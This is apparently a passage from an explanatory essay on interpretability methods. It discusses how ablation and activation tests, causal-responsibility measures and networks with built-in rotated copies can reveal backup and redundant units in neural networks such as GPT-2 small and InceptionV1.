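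In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, so there is nothing left for Billy's to hit. Mueller classes the backup heads of language models as preemption. Gong and colleagues report that removing the three main heads from GPT-2 small changed the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. When backups compensate this well, a researcher could easily overlook both the main cause and the backup, although Mueller says that simple ablations would find the main cause and miss only the backup.

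*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that is meant to handle such cases. A set of variables caused an outcome if changing the set would have prevented the outcome while certain other variables stayed at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set would have been enough. In the preemption case, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle then stays whole, so her throw was the cause. Similarly, we can remove a unit from a network while keeping its backup's activation at the original value, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads.

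If both rocks hit the bottle at once, taking away the other throw while holding the remaining facts fixed doesn't save the bottle, because Billy's rock actually hit it. Only the pair of throws meets the definition of a cause, and each throw is part of that cause. Similarly, if two curve detectors respond to an image and either is enough for the right answer, the pair caused that answer.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an earlier measure, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, that assigns each cause a degree of responsibility:

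responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. Each rock gets a responsibility of 1/2, because the other rock has to be gone before it matters. If any one of ten curve detectors is enough on every image, k is 9 and each detector gets 1/10. If each image instead needs one particular detector, that detector gets 1 and the others get 0. When the images are spread evenly across the ten detectors, each detector's average is again 1/10. Like the average loss, average responsibility can't distinguish detectors that back each other up from detectors that handle different images, although the values for individual images can.

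Finding k exactly can mean searching a very large number of combinations. Urbaniak and colleagues' method instead averages over a sample of combinations, which makes it feasible for larger models but can miss a rare combination that matters.

Mueller recommends a more practical remedy, which is to activate units as well as remove them. Either rock breaks the bottle when thrown alone, so adding one cause at a time to a situation without any reveals both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine the two kinds of test to sort connections into three types. With an outcome worth 10 points, two equal inputs would give:

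| How the receiving component combines its inputs | Loss when one goes | Loss when both go | Gain from restoring one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ADDER: the contributions add up | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| AND: both are necessary | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections of each type in GPT-2 small, the damage followed this pattern. The OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected of backups, but the ADDER connections contributed most to the output. This fits Mueller's concession that effects in neural networks usually add up, so that each cause has a measurable effect. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Explanations can still leave out components with small effects, because researchers often keep only those whose effect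 exceeds a threshold.

Activation tests can mislead when the members of a family handle different images. If a researcher activates either the left-facing or the right-facing dog pathway in InceptionV1 on a picture without a dog, the later unit that detects heads facing either direction should respond. The two pathways then look like interchangeable inputs to an OR, but on a photograph of a right-facing dog, the left-facing pathway may respond too weakly to replace the right-facing one. To establish that one member can back up another, a researcher has to remove the member being backed up on the images it normally handles.

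Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that every part of a network can look sufficient and none necessary even when no part compensates for another. Suppose a network answers "husky" whenever two detectors' activations total more than 4. Each detector outputs 5 on a photograph of a husky and 1 on a photograph of a wolf, for totals of 10 and 2. Copying one detector's activation from the husky run into the wolf run raises the wolf total to 6 and changes the answer to "husky", so each detector looks sufficient. Removing one detector from the husky run lowers the total to 5 and leaves the answer unchanged, so neither looks necessary. Copying measures the difference between a detector's activations on the two photographs, which is 4, while removal measures its whole activation on one photograph, which is 5 for the husky. Disagreement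 between the two tests is therefore not evidence that one detector backs up the other.

### What removing the whole family proves

If accuracy collapses when the researcher removes all ten curve detectors, and removing random groups does much less damage, the network's answers on those images depend on something in the curve detectors' activity. This result establishes that the group is necessary only for the replacement value and images tested, and it leaves open whether every detector was necessary, what information the network lost, and how later layers use that information.

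*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that a successful group ablation can leave a lot unexplained. The study tested all 4,096 subsets of chosen groups of 12 neurons in small language models. In one model, setting a group to zero reduced the preference for the right answer on questions about capital cities by 27%, and the result carried over to new questions. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the group's activations with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing, because they were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on this constant signal, and the study found no evidence that the group carried information about any particular city.

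A second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character in *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step, and in 28 of 32 cases the model came to prefer the first-step answer (in this example, "Simba") to the correct one ("Scar"). Between one and eight of the 12 neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough. This was more common when the model had been less confident, although Yavuz calls the pattern exploratory.

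Finding a single correct explanation can be just as hard. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks trained on simple tasks and, by Yavuz's account, found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could fit several interpretations. A group ablation that confirms one explanation of the curve detectors may therefore confirm others too.

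Changing the activations of a family of detectors can reveal more about what they represent than deleting them. A researcher could shift the activations of the ten curve detectors by one place at every image position, so that each unit takes its neighbour's value. Later layers would receive the same amount of curve activity in the same places, but with every curve turned by roughly 36 degrees. If this does as much damage as setting the units to zero, the network probably depends on the orientation of curves. If it does much less, the presence of a curve matters more than its angle. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar substitution in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the signal for 42 characters with the signals for other counts, which changed the model's predictions of the line break.

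### Networks with built-in copies

Researchers risk an incomplete list of members only because they have to find the family in a trained network. A designer can avoid this by building the family into the network. Olah and colleagues describe the general method, which forces the weights to follow exactly the symmetry that ordinary networks learn only roughly. Training adjusts one template, and the network derives all the rotated copies from it. The idea has a long history, and Olah and colleagues mention a 2011 model that moved, rotated and scaled a single edge filter.

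In their own network, loosely based on InceptionV1, half of the units were rotated copies of shared templates, with 16 copies per template. The copies are identical except for rotation and are spaced every 22.5 degrees around the full circle. Deleting a template deletes all 16 copies. If a layer of this kind had 480 units, like mixed3b, its 240 rotated units would come from only 15 templates, so 15 removals would test every rotated family.

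The symmetry also reduces the number of pairs to test. Sixteen copies form 120 pairs, but if the researcher shows every test image at all 16 angles, the damage from removing a pair should depend only on the angle between its members. That angle has eight possible values, from 22.5 to 180 degrees, so eight tests can replace 120. Pairs separated by the same angle will still give slightly different results because of the pixel grid.

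Olah and colleagues reported no ablations of this network, and its low accuracy would make them hard to interpret. They call its test accuracy "abysmal" but give no figure. If a network classifies only 10% of images correctly, no ablation can lower its accuracy by more than 10 points, and a small drop may only reflect that low starting point. A researcher could still measure how client units respond to drawn curves, but this would not show how much a competent classifier depends on them.

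The built-in copies may not have caused the poor accuracy, since Olah and colleagues did not try to tune the network. Bökman and Kahl built small networks with mirrored pairs that were almost as accurate as ordinary ones trained on flipped images. Those networks would be better for comparing the effects of removing one copy and removing both, although they cover only mirrored pairs and small photographs.

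Even in a well-tuned network, removing a template might not remove the feature. Two templates could both learn to detect curves, perhaps with different radii, and the invariant units could also carry some of the signal. The results also would not transfer directly to InceptionV1. Its curve detectors have gaps and unequal weights, so when one is removed, a neighbour might compensate less well than it would in a network that forces all the copies to match.
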